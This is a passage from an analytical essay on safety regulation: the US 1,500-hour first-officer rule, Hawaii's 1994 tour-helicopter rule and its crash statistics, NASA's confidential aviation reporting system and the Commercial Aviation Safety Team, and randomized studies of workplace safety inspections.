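Training results are an indirect measure of safety, because a pilot who fails the course never carries passengers and one who needs extra sessions may end up as safe as anyone else. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they only infer a link between training performance and safety. Most of them also worked at universities that train pilots, and they recommended letting graduates of accredited flight programmes qualify with 750 hours. Their evidence counts against the idea that 1,500 hours reliably produces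 better-prepared first officers, but it doesn't show whether those hours help a pilot years later in an emergency.

### Europe's lower minimum

Most European countries still let first officers start with about 250 hours, according to Reason. A comparison cited by Shane found that their highest licence requires similar experience to the American one. However, a pilot can join an airline in those countries without that licence.

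European airlines commonly recruit from programmes that train beginners directly as airliner co-pilots. Flying's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training* reports that the foundation, an independent safety organisation, urged the United States to study such programmes around the world. The programmes test students' competence at each stage and have them practise the skills that an airline crew needs. An American who builds up 1,500 flying hours by teaching beginners in a small aircraft may get little practice at working with a second pilot or flying a jet.

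The FAA considered a special licence of this kind when it wrote the 2013 regulation. Just over half of the 79 commenters supported it. The agency declined to create one for the time being, citing the risk of such a large change and the limited data from abroad.

If the extra hours made a very large difference, American airlines should be noticeably safer than European airlines flying similar aircraft. A proper test would compare accidents per flight by how many hours first officers had when hired, allowing for differences in selection and training. Total deaths would be a poor substitute because the Germanwings co-pilot's deliberate crash in 2015 would account for 150 of them.

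Large airlines in Europe routinely operate with first officers who have far fewer than 1,500 hours, but this doesn't show that 250 hours was adequate at an airline like Colgan. A low minimum is much easier to defend when the airline chooses its students carefully and trains them well. A former Colgan pilot said he became a captain on a new type of aircraft after a seven-day classroom course and ten simulator sessions, and then flew with first officers who had 300 or 350 hours.

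### Pay, supply and the case for keeping the rule

The best argument for the rule may concern pay more than skill. When airlines can easily replace a first officer, that pilot may hesitate to challenge a captain, report fatigue or refuse an unsafe flight. If the rule makes pilots scarcer, it gives them more bargaining power. Starting pay for first officers at regional airlines was about $21 per flight hour in 2009, or $30 adjusted for inflation. In 2022 two regional subsidiaries of American Airlines raised it to $90. A first officer on that pay can book a hotel room and take a day off sick, which the Colgan first officer could not easily afford to do.

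Supporters of the rule can also point to three accidents identified by the FAA in which the package of rules would probably have cut the risk by about 75%. In all three, both pilots fell short of the new standards for their positions. Experience may help most in rare situations that training courses do not cover. Supporters can add that airlines have been very safe since 2010, so it would be rash to remove one part of the system without knowing how much it contributes.

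But requiring a minimum number of hours is an expensive way to raise pay. Some of the money might prevent more accidents if airlines spent it on maintenance or training. Congress could also protect pilots who call in sick or report fatigue, without limiting who can become a pilot.

Both sides have money at stake, since a shortage raises the wages of the union's members and low minimums save regional airlines money. They also disagree about whether there is a shortage. ALPA counts nearly 64,000 new airline transport certificates from July 2013 to March 2023, against about 40,000 pilots hired. But a consultant told Reason that about a third of people with the certificate fly privately or for companies other than airlines. That leaves roughly 43,000 for the airlines, close to the number hired. The consultant's firm found a milder shortage in Canada and cited the lack of a 1,500-hour rule there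 as one reason.

The rule may also move some risk outside the airlines. A new commercial pilot has to fly another 1,250 hours, usually with less supervision than an airline would provide. Private pilots with third-class medical certificates have 1.4 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, and at that rate 1,250 hours would carry about a 1.7% chance of a fatal accident. The added risk is probably much smaller, because many of these pilots work as instructors and someone would have taught those lessons anyway. But it falls partly on students and passengers in small aircraft, and airline statistics would not include it.

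Airlines have tried to avoid the requirement. In 2022 the regional carrier Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own school with 750 hours, the minimum for military pilots. Werfelman's *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* reports that a former head of both the FAA and the pilots' union supported the plan because he thought structured training was worth more than hundreds of unsupervised hours in a single-engine aircraft. The FAA refused, saying the change would harm safety.

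Another regional airline, SkyWest, won approval in 2025 to run scheduled flights under the charter rules through a subsidiary that operates 30-seat jets. The 1,500-hour requirement for first officers does not cover these flights. If more airlines follow, some passengers will travel under looser rules while the main airline figures stay the same.

The minimum was still in force in 2026. Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it made its request, had become head of the FAA, and in December 2025 he told a Senate committee that he backed the 1,500 hours in combination with structured training. *Airline Pilot Hiring Up Nearly 40% At ATP* (Walsh, 2026) reports that, by the school's own count, airlines hired more than 1,170 graduates of ATP Flight School, one of the large schools, in 12 months.

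## Hawaii's safety rule for tour helicopters

The aviation rules described so far govern who may fly. In 1994 the FAA issued an emergency rule for air tours in Hawaii that controlled how high they flew, what flotation gear they carried and how they planned each flight. After the rule took effect, helicopter tours crashed about half as often per hour of flying, but more people died in the crashes.

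### The crashes behind the rule

Hawaii's helicopter tours grew from about 63,000 flights in 1982 to 101,000 in 1991, according to the FAA's *Air Tour Operators in the State of Hawaii* (1994). Companies sold close views of waterfalls, cliffs and lava. Between July 1991 and July 1994, helicopter and aeroplane tours had 20 accidents. Five of these were fatal and killed 24 people in total, as many as had died in the previous nine years.

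A helicopter can land safely after its engine fails, because air flowing up through the rotor keeps it spinning. The pilot needs enough height or forward speed for this to work, and somewhere flat to land. A pilot hovering low beside a waterfall may have none of these. Flight manuals show the dangerous combinations of height and speed on a chart that pilots call the deadman's curve.

Two emergencies on 14 July 1994 suggested how much flotation gear could matter. A tour helicopter carrying seven people lost power off Kauai. It had no floats, and the passengers did not have time to put on the lifejackets stowed on board. Three people drowned. Later that day another lost power off Molokai. It had floats, which gave everyone time to put on a lifejacket, and they all swam ashore.

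Other pilots had flown into bad weather. In September 1992 one continued towards mountains hidden by thunderstorms, and all seven people on board died.

### What the rule required

Special Federal Aviation Regulation 71 took effect on 26 October 1994. A single-engine tour helicopter flying beyond the shore had to have floats, or everyone on board had to wear a lifejacket. Before each flight, the operator had to calculate how much the helicopter could weigh and still hover in the expected conditions. The pilot had to follow that plan and stay out of the deadman's curve except when entering or leaving a hover. Tours also had to stay at least 1,500 feet from the ground and from any person or property.

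The FAA expected the extra height to give pilots more time to find a landing place. It also expected fewer accidents in cloud, because a stricter weather standard applied at the greater height. In uncontrolled airspace, a pilot flying by sight at 1,200 feet or lower only had to stay out of cloud, but a pilot above that height had to stay at least 500 feet below it. A tour at 1,500 feet therefore needed the cloud base to be at least 2,000 feet above the ground, and the company would have to cancel if the cloud was lower. The FAA expected the rule to cost $2 million over three years, mostly from cancelled tours.

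The agency considered a 500-foot minimum, which would have cost operators about $81 per seat each year instead of $989. It rejected that option as less safe.

### The operators' objections

The operators predicted that the rule would cause more cloud accidents. Cloud often forms at or above 1,500 feet around Hawaii's mountains, and they argued that a pilot flying lower could stay beneath it and keep the ground in sight. They also said the rule would make collisions more likely by crowding aircraft at one height.

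Both predictions about cloud are reasonable. A higher minimum altitude keeps pilots away from cloud if they cancel or turn back in poor weather, but brings them closer to it if they fly anyway.

The operators had money at stake, and tourism groups reported that bookings had dropped by 40 to 50%. The NTSB had no financial stake, but its *Safety Recommendation* (1995) also urged the FAA to consider whether the height limits might make tours less safe. The operators' association challenged the rule in court and lost in March 1995. The court held that the recent crashes justified issuing the rule as an emergency measure.

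The FAA soon relaxed the height limit in practice. By 1997, when the FAA's *Air Tour Operators in the State of Hawaii* extended the rule, most operators had permission to fly helicopters as low as 500 feet at approved sites. The sites had to be clear of people and buildings, and pilots had to show that they could reach an emergency landing area there without engine power. Accidents after 1994 are therefore weak evidence of what a strict 1,500-foot minimum would have done.

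### Crashes before and after

In *Crashes of sightseeing helicopter tours in Hawaii* (2009), Wren Haaland, Dennis Shanahan and Susan Baker of Johns Hopkins University compared crashes in 1981–94 with those in 1995–2008. They estimated that the crash rate fell by 47%, according to Medical Xpress' *Sightseeing helicopter crashes in Hawaii decrease following FAA regulations* (2009). The Flight Safety Foundation puts the earlier rate at 3.4 crashes per 100,000 hours, which implies a later rate of about 1.8. De Voogt and Brause repeat the study's crash counts in *A Regional Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis in Hawaii* (2023).

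| Helicopter tour crashes | 1981–94 | 1995–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 37 | 22 |
| Fatal crashes | 8 | 8 |
| Crashes involving a malfunction | 19 | 15 |
| Crashes into the ocean | 8 | 1 |
| Crashes after flying by sight into cloud or poor visibility | 2 | 7 |

Hawaii had no official statistics on tour flight hours, according to the Honolulu Advertiser (2009), so the crash rates depend on an estimate of those hours. Dividing the crashes by the rates gives about 78,000 hours a year before the rule and 87,000 after it. Those figures are plausible because one operator told the FAA in 2003 that the industry had flown well over 80,000 hours in every year since 1985. The result also doesn't depend much on the estimate, since the rate would still have fallen by 41% if flying had not grown at all.

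The types of crash that became rarer are mostly ones the rule addressed. Crashes into the ocean fell from eight to one. When an engine fails over water, floats can turn a crash into an emergency landing that does too little damage to count as an accident. If no crash involved both a malfunction and poor visibility, these two categories account for all 22 of the later crashes. The earlier period had 16 crashes of other kinds. In one accident from that period, a heavily loaded helicopter lost rotor speed as it left a low hover and sank into a ravine. Flight planning and extra height should prevent this sort of accident.

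Deaths per flight hour, however, rose by more than half after the rule. The 16 fatal crashes killed 55 people. AviationPros' *Air Tour Crashes Put Safety Under a Cloud* counts 35 deaths on Hawaii's helicopter tours from 1995 to early 2007, which leaves at most 20 for the 14 years before the rule. A few crashes of full helicopters could account for the increase.

### Did the height rule push pilots into cloud?

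Crashes in poor visibility, which are usually fatal, rose from 5% of all crashes before the rule to 32% after it. Part of that increase came from other crashes becoming less common, but crashes in poor visibility were also about three times as frequent per hour flown. There were only nine of them in 28 years, however. If the risk per hour had stayed the same, there would have been about a 12% chance of seven or more of the nine happening after the rule.

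Baker, who directed the research, thought the FAA should reconsider the 1,500-foot minimum. If the minimum did lead pilots into cloud, the rule itself would have moved careful pilots from one danger towards another, so this would not be risk compensation.

The FAA's *Air Tour Operators in the State of Hawaii* (2003), which made the rule permanent, seems to contradict the study. The FAA counted seven helicopter accidents related to weather or low flying in 1982–94 and two in 1995–2002, and the rate fell from 5.95 to 2.43 per million flights. The two analyses can both be right, because the FAA combined accidents in bad weather with accidents caused by flying low, and its figures end six years before the study's.

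The FAA used the fall in accidents to predict that the height rule would save 11 lives on helicopter tours over the next ten years. But the seven earlier accidents killed 11 people and the two later ones killed 13. Deaths per million flights rose from about 9 to 16, so if the FAA had applied the same method to deaths, it would have predicted more deaths under the rule. Two accidents are far too few to support either prediction.

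Individual crashes give the operators' theory mixed support. In June 1998 a tour helicopter flying by sight hit a cloud-covered mountainside on Kauai, killing all six people aboard. In 2004 another Kauai pilot entered cloud, became disoriented and lost control, as the untrained pilots in the Illinois experiment had. He and his four passengers died. The NTSB cited his inexperience with local weather and the FAA's failure to enforce its own rule, according to FlightGlobal's *US safety board says new FAA regulation would not have prevented sightseeing crashes*. AeroSafety World (2007) reports that investigations of this crash and one in 2005 found pilots breaking or misunderstanding the height rule, and that the local FAA office was about ten inspectors short. If a pilot was already flying below the minimum height, the crash doesn't support the operators' theory, because the pilot had not climbed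 into cloud to obey the rule.

Investigators could test the theory by checking, for each crash, whether the pilot was at the legal minimum altitude when they met cloud and whether the air below was clear. They could also compare operators with and without permission to fly at 500 feet. The tour company Blue Hawaiian said in 2009 that the FAA had become more willing to let pilots fly lower to avoid cloud. De Voogt and Brause found only one crash in poor visibility among 28 helicopter accidents from 2008 to 2017, which might suggest that this flexibility helped, but the 28 include training and other flights as well as tours.

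### What else could explain the changes

The FAA acted after three exceptionally bad years, so accidents might have fallen without a new rule. There were 20 tour accidents from July 1991 to July 1994. Even if all of them involved helicopters, at least 17 of the study's 37 earlier crashes happened outside those years, or about 1.5 a year, compared with 1.6 a year after the rule. The earlier figure should be slightly higher, because at least one of the 20 accidents involved an aeroplane. Tours were also less common in the 1980s, so the rate per flight probably did improve on that decade, but by much less than 47%.

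Bad luck alone is very unlikely to produce such a cluster. More likely, tours had become more dangerous or accident records had become more complete. If pilots were flying lower to compete for customers, the rule may have ended that danger. But the FAA was also inspecting operators more closely, and after the July 1994 crashes it asked every company to stop and review its safety practices.

The tour fleet also shrank, from about 97 helicopters in 1994 to 66 in 1997, although passenger numbers grew. If the companies that left had older helicopters or weaker pilots, their departure would have improved the industry's average safety. The rule may have contributed to this, since it made tours more expensive to run.

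Operators attributed the drop in crashes to better training and more reliable engines, among other things. Crashes fell by 15, and a decline in malfunctions accounts for only four of those, so engines cannot explain most of the drop. Shanahan pointed out that mechanical problems caused most crashes and that the 1994 rule did not address maintenance. The FAA conceded in 2003 that the drop might have several causes it could not measure, but it still credited the rule.

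The rise in cloud crashes has other possible causes. Companies may have hired more pilots who did not know the local weather, and investigators may have become more likely to record poor visibility. I think there is fairly good evidence that the rule reduced crashes into the sea and during low flying, but much weaker evidence that its height limit caused crashes in cloud.

### Tours in other places

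The emergency rule applied only to Hawaii, so researchers could compare the change in crash rates there with the change in other states, as they did for seat belt laws.

No one appears to have published a proper before-and-after comparison. AVweb's *Less Regulation, More Personal Responsibility (Amended)* gives a rate of 2.7 accidents per 100,000 hours for American air tours from 2000 to 2010. Hawaii's later rate of about 1.8 is lower, but the national figure includes aeroplanes and Hawaii itself, and there is no matching figure from before 1994. AviationPros counts 20 tour helicopter accidents in Hawaii over about a decade, ten in Arizona and eight in Alaska, but doesn't report how much tours flew in each state. Arizona would also be hard to compare with Hawaii because the Grand Canyon already had its own special flight rules.

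The FAA's *National Air Tour Safety Standards* (2007) made another test possible. They required lifejackets and floats for tours over water nationwide, but an FAA spokesman told the Honolulu Advertiser that little would change in Hawaii. If flotation gear saves lives, drownings after emergency landings should have become less common elsewhere after 2007, with no similar change in Hawaii. The spokesman justified the national rule by citing a fall of about 50% in Hawaii's accident rate, so the FAA was relying on the simple before-and-after comparison.

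### Later crashes and changes

Hawaii's tour helicopters crashed six times in 2018 and four times in 2019, according to Civil Beat's *Tour Helicopter Crashes and Flights Have Escalated in Recent Years* (2020). In the previous 20 years, only 2007 had as many as four crashes. The companies reported that flights had grown by nearly 67% in a decade, which explains only part of the rise in crashes. In December 2019 a helicopter flew into cloud on Kauai and hit the ground, killing all seven people on board.

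After that crash, the NTSB (2022) called for weather cameras, better radio coverage and flight tracking, and training to help pilots recognise worsening weather. It had first recommended such training for Hawaii's tour pilots in 2007, but the FAA never required it. These measures could reduce crashes in cloud whatever the minimum flying height. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it had installed five cameras in Hawaii and planned 21 more.

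In 2023 the FAA introduced a new process for approving lower flights in Hawaii, according to Fortune's *Stunning tourist paradise marred by fatal plane crashes* (2024). In April 2024 the FAA required tour companies to adopt formal safety management systems, and in May Congress gave the agency three years to tighten the rules for flights with the doors removed, according to Travel Weekly's *Here's how to find safer helicopter tours for clients* (2024).

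On 3 July 2024 the NTSB warned the FAA that some Hawaii tour operators were drifting towards risky practices in bad weather. Eight days later a tour helicopter crashed off Kauai, killing three people, according to Civil Beat's *Fatal Kauai Helicopter Crash Intensifies Spotlight on Air Tour Industry* (2024). Turbulence, not cloud, caused the crash. Winds blowing down from the coastal cliffs made the rotor hub strike its mast, and the helicopter broke up in the air, according to Beat of Hawaii's *Why Hawaii Helicopter Crashes Keep Happening*.

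## Confidential incident reports and voluntary safety programmes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Aviation has since built several systems for passing on such warnings, and some people credit them more than the rules for making flying safe. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins points out that American airlines agreed in the late 1990s to share safety data and not to compete on safety. He would like AI companies to do the same. If operators already want to avoid accidents, perhaps they mostly lack information.

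### What went wrong on Flight 514

The flight had diverted to Dulles because of bad weather. About 44 miles from the airport, the controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain said that 1,800 feet was "the bottom", and the first officer started down. That altitude was safe only much closer to the airport, and the approach chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the area they were crossing. The captain noticed that figure during the descent but decided that the clearance overrode it.

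The pilots believed that if there was high ground ahead, a controller would give them an altitude limit when clearing them for an approach. The controller believed they were navigating for themselves and would follow the chart. The chart didn't help, because its side view left out the higher limit.

United's pilots had worked out their own mistake after landing and reported it through an internal programme, begun that January, which promised not to punish them. A warning about this particular approach might well have changed the TWA captain's mind, since he already had doubts.

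But the FAA already knew about the confusion. The Air Force had questioned the approach procedures in 1967, and TWA itself had written to the FAA in 1970 that the wording of clearances could lead to disaster. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to resolve the problem among the crash's contributing factors. Linda Connell, a former head of the national reporting system, says in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality* that United had also told the FAA about its pilots' confusion, and that the agency replied that it didn't know what to do with the information. Better sharing could have warned the crew, but the FAA also needed to act on what it had been told.

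In response to the crash, the FAA also told controllers to give altitude limits with such clearances and ordered every airline to fit a ground proximity warning system by December 1975. The system uses a radio altimeter to measure height above the ground and sounds an alarm if the ground is approaching too fast. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the requirement to fit the system was the most significant result of the accident. The agency reports that the system and its successor helped cut crashes of this kind from one in every three million flights to fewer than one in 20 million.

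That is a fall of about 85%, though it is another simple comparison over time. The original device also gave little warning when the ground rose steeply. A version introduced in 1997 compares the aircraft's position, found by satellite, with a stored map of the terrain. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, counted 20 airliners that the newer device had saved from certain disaster in five years, according to AeroSafety World's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*.

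### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and at first collected the reports itself, but it received none in the first six months. The pilots' union, ALPA, told the FAA that it could not be the recipient because it could also suspend pilots' certificates. NASA, which does not regulate pilots, took over in April 1976, with the FAA paying. The new system received 1,464 reports in the next three months, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA had also agreed to offer strong protection from penalties, so the change of recipient may not explain the whole difference.

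Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else in aviation can report an unsafe event or condition. Two analysts read each report within five working days. Many of the analysts are former pilots or controllers. If a report describes an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix it. They may also telephone the person who filed the report to clear up details.

The reporter's name and address appear on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts remove other identifying details, so airports often appear in the public database as "ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original report, according to its *ASRS Program Briefing*.

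The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections for people who file reports. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA also waives penalties for people who filed a report when it learns of the violation in some other way. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and a controller reports it. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the certificate if the pilot can produce the stamped strip that proves a report was filed.

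The waiver has four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The five-year condition stops pilots from counting on the waiver every time they are careless. A finding stays on the record even when the FAA waives the penalty, so a pilot who relies on the waiver once generally can't do so again for five years. NASA also passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing the names.

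The waiver is valuable to pilots only because the FAA could otherwise penalise them, so some of the incentive to report comes from the compulsory rules. But Connell said that about 42% of reports don't involve breaking a rule, so many people report without needing the protection.

### What the reports have achieved

The system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts by its fiftieth anniversary, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Some led to simple fixes. In 2023 the FAA agreed to correct a mismatch between two official charts after an alert about it. Pilots also complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, and the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors.

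Other reports helped to shape rules. NASA cites the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from unrelated conversation and tasks during critical parts of a flight. The reports helped to identify the problem, and the rule then imposed the same restriction on every airline.

NASA says the number of accidents the reporting system has prevented is unknowable. The reports also can't show whether a hazard is becoming more common. NASA warns that they are not a random sample, because some people know more about the system or are more willing to use it than others. A rise in reports of near collisions at one airport might mean that the airport has become more dangerous or that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

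More reports have not produced more alerts. In its first quarter the system issued 130 alerts, or about 43 a month, one for every 11 reports. In February 2026 it issued 36, one for every 246 reports. NASA may have become more selective about sending alerts, and it also uses reports for research and training. But the figures are consistent with the criticism in *Motivations for Incident Reporting* that many reports only describe hazards operators already understand but find hard to avoid. Some of the money spent on reporting might prevent more accidents if operators used it to fix those hazards.

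### Why accident investigators work outside the regulator

From 1940 the Civil Aeronautics Board both wrote the safety rules and investigated crashes. If a rule was inadequate, the board had to find fault with its own work. Congress gave the rule-writing to the new FAA in 1958 and moved investigations to the NTSB in 1967, but both agencies were then part of the Department of Transportation. The NTSB became fully independent in 1975, a few months before it publicly criticised the FAA over Flight 514.

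Woolard (2026) argues in the undergraduate thesis *Divided by Design* that only an agency with no stake in the rules could have reached that conclusion. Woolard also calls the separation necessary for lasting improvements in airline safety. I think that goes too far, because airlines had already become much safer by 1934, when the Commerce Department both regulated flying and recorded the causes of accidents. Still, an investigator who never has to defend the existing rules is more likely to notice when they fail.

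The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The FAA must reply to each one but may decline to act, as it did when the board recommended weather training for Hawaii's tour pilots.

American law also keeps safety investigations separate from other inquiries, so that witnesses have less reason to stay silent. According to *Criminal liability of pilots in aviation accident cases* (Choi, 2025), this protection is incomplete because courts can order the release of some investigation records. Pilots who report a near miss to NASA are better protected, because NASA can't disclose their names after removing them from its records.

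### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

In May 1996 a fire broke out in the hold of a ValuJet airliner, which crashed into the Florida Everglades. Robert Wright, who led the FAA headquarters team handling the accident, recalls in AVweb's *Making GA Safety Policy* that the agency took about a month to find a violation that let it ground the airline. ValuJet seemed to meet the minimum standards. Wright and some colleagues concluded that an airline could obey the rules and still be unsafe.

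The next year two federal commissions called for an 80% cut in the accident rate by 2007, according to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to work towards that goal. Its members can speak in confidence, and no one may pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007).

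CAST's analysis teams study past accidents of one type, work out what went wrong at each step and propose measures that might have prevented them. Its implementation teams decide which measures are practical and how to introduce them. CAST's members then agree on priorities and build the chosen measures, called safety enhancements, into their normal work. A separate group tracks whether the measures are working and looks for new risks. CAST began with three types of accident: flying into the ground, accidents during approach and landing, and loss of control.

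The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) ranks the causes of accidents by fatality risk. An accident that kills everyone on board counts as one full planeload, and an accident that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1, whatever the size of the aircraft. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 American airline accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. Together they amount to 13.9 planeloads, an average of about a fifth each. The chart lists equipment failures other than engine failures first, followed by loss of control and flying into the ground.

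This method directs effort towards the accidents that kill most of the people on board. But it relies on past crashes, and the team has increasingly used reports and recorded flight data to look for risks that have not yet killed anyone. CAST and similar groups have since become part of a new body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team.

### The 83% fall

Between 1998 and 2008, the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83%, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. The FAA is a member of CAST, so it has a stake in the result. Wright gives the same percentage for the fatal accident rate, which is a different measure. An accident that kills one person on a full airliner counts as one fatal accident but adds almost nothing to fatality risk.

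The NTSB also found a large improvement, using its own time periods. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American airlines had 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, and the later rate was about a fifth of the earlier one.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the choice of years. One person died in American airline accidents in 1998 and three died in 2008, so the 83% can't come from comparing deaths in those two years. Figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics give an average of 115 deaths a year from 1990 to 1997 and 16 a year from 2002 to 2008, a fall of 86%. The average for all the years from 1998 to 2008 is 43, a fall of 62%, if the only deaths counted for 2001 are those of the 260 people on board the American Airlines flight that crashed in November. Stopping in 2008 also leaves out the 2009 Colgan crash.

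Flying was already becoming safer before CAST existed. A study described by Werfelman (2024) found that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had roughly halved every ten years for five decades. If American airlines had simply followed that trend, their risk in 2008 would have been 50% of its 1998 level. The reported figure is 17%, about two-thirds lower than the trend predicts. Only this extra fall would need a special explanation, and CAST would have to share the credit for it. A document published by the road safety agency NHTSA (2016) attributes the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

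General aviation offers a rough comparison. In 1997 it got a similar team, which studied accidents and published several reports in the early 2000s. Wright says very little was done to put the findings into practice, and the fatal accident rate stagnated while the airline rate kept falling. This suggests that sharing knowledge does little good unless someone acts on it. But private pilots fly without an airline's managers, dispatchers and training departments, so the airlines might have improved faster even without CAST.

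A better test would compare airlines that adopt the same measure at different times. If the measure works, the hazard it addresses should decline first at the airlines that adopt it early. Recorded flight data could make this test possible, because near misses such as unstable landing approaches are common enough to count. But airlines would have to let independent researchers see the data, and CAST's confidentiality rules could make that difficult.

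### Voluntary measures and the legal minimum

Voluntary programmes have some advantages over rules. The FAA can introduce one without first showing that the lives saved will justify the cost, and airlines may be franker about their mistakes when the information can't lead to a penalty. Voss worried about competition from airlines that adopt none of these programmes, but he thought the voluntary approach had been very successful at reducing accidents.

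Voss worried that the gap between a legal airline and a safe one was already large and would grow. Each new voluntary measure makes the careful airlines safer but leaves the legal minimum unchanged. In 2012 American airlines could still choose whether to monitor recorded flight data, which Voss said would be compulsory anywhere else in the world. Congress had ordered some improvements in its 2010 Act, but only after the Colgan crash.

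If careful airlines improve and the others stay the same, the gap between them widens, but nobody is less safe and passengers as a whole are better off. The benefit is smaller than if every airline improved. Suppose careful airlines operate 90% of flights, and the others have five times their accident rate, which gives the others 36% of accidents. If only the careful airlines adopt a measure that halves the risk, total accidents fall by 32%, and the other airlines, with a tenth of the flights, then have 53% of the accidents. If a rule made every airline adopt the measure, accidents would fall by 50%.

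The gap becomes dangerous if the careful airlines lose business to cheaper rivals. The agreement not to compete on safety could make this worse. It encourages airlines to share data, but it also makes it harder for passengers to learn which airline is safer and pay more to fly with it.

The FAA can put pressure on airlines without writing a new rule for each measure. Its inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks CAST identified, and they can watch the airline more closely if it has not. This probably works best on airlines that are merely slow to act. An airline determined to do only what the law requires could consider a risk, decline to spend money on it and accept the extra inspections.

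## Workplace inspections and university chemistry laboratories

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Random selection removes that difference, so the programme is the closest thing to an experiment on whether enforcing safety rules prevents injuries.

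### The California inspections

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared changes in injuries at 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had chosen at random for inspection with changes at 409 that were eligible but not chosen. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with an eligible one in the same industry and region, taking the closest in size when several qualified.

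The researchers measured injuries by workers' compensation claims rather than by the injury logs that employers must keep. In testimony to Congress about the study, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find gaps in these logs and make employers keep them more carefully, so recorded injuries can rise even as actual injuries fall. Injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal government fined a few of them heavily for poor record-keeping.

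After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The paper's 95% confidence intervals appear to be on a logarithmic scale, and convert to about 2 to 16% for injuries and 8 to 40% for costs. Costs may have fallen further than injuries because inspections mainly prevented serious injuries, but the intervals overlap enough that the two effects could be the same size.

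The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment. They estimated that inspections raised it by 2.7%, with an interval from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimate for sales was less precise and does not rule out a fall of about 8%.

The study fell slightly short of a randomised trial, the "gold standard" that Levine told Congress it had met. The researchers knew which firms Cal/OSHA had drawn, but not the list it had drawn them from, so they built the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a chosen firm, and a few skipped firms may have ended up in the comparison group. A Department of Labor review therefore rated the causal evidence "moderate", although it noted that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

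### Federal inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, ran an inspection lottery with better records. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme listed workplaces with high injury rates. When a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, software randomly selected which ones to inspect.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) over five years, a fall of 9%. Being selected in the lottery had a smaller effect. In an appendix, they report that workplaces chosen for inspection had about 3.5% fewer serious injuries than those not chosen, with an interval of roughly 0.2 to 6.6%.

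The two figures differ because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the chosen workplaces, and by the fifth year they had visited 28% of the workplaces that weren't chosen. Averaged over the five years, the share inspected was about 50 percentage points higher in the chosen group. Dividing 3.5% by 0.5 gives an effect of about 7% per inspection, somewhat below the published 9%.

Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, gives a more cautious estimate in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. It reports the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which found that inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 per workplace. The result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is probably too low because it does not correct for comparison workplaces that were inspected later. The true effect may lie between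 the two estimates.

Li and Singleton (2019), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme by comparing workplaces just above and just below an injury-rate cutoff. OSHA put workplaces above the cutoff on its priority list. Those just above it were about 23 percentage points more likely to be inspected than those just below, although the two groups were almost equally dangerous. In their 2017 draft, Li and Singleton estimate that an inspection cut injuries leading to time off, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20% in the following calendar year. They found no significant effect on the total injury rate, or on any rate in later years.

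In a separate evaluation of the programme, *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. They also compared worksites on either side of the cutoffs. There was no significant change in injuries or later violations with either method, but together the results could rule out only a fall in injuries of more than 40% after an inspection. They are therefore consistent with a fall of 9%, or even 20%.

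| Study | Comparison | Effect of an inspection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | 409 California firms and 409 matched firms | 9.4% fewer injuries | About 2 to 16% |
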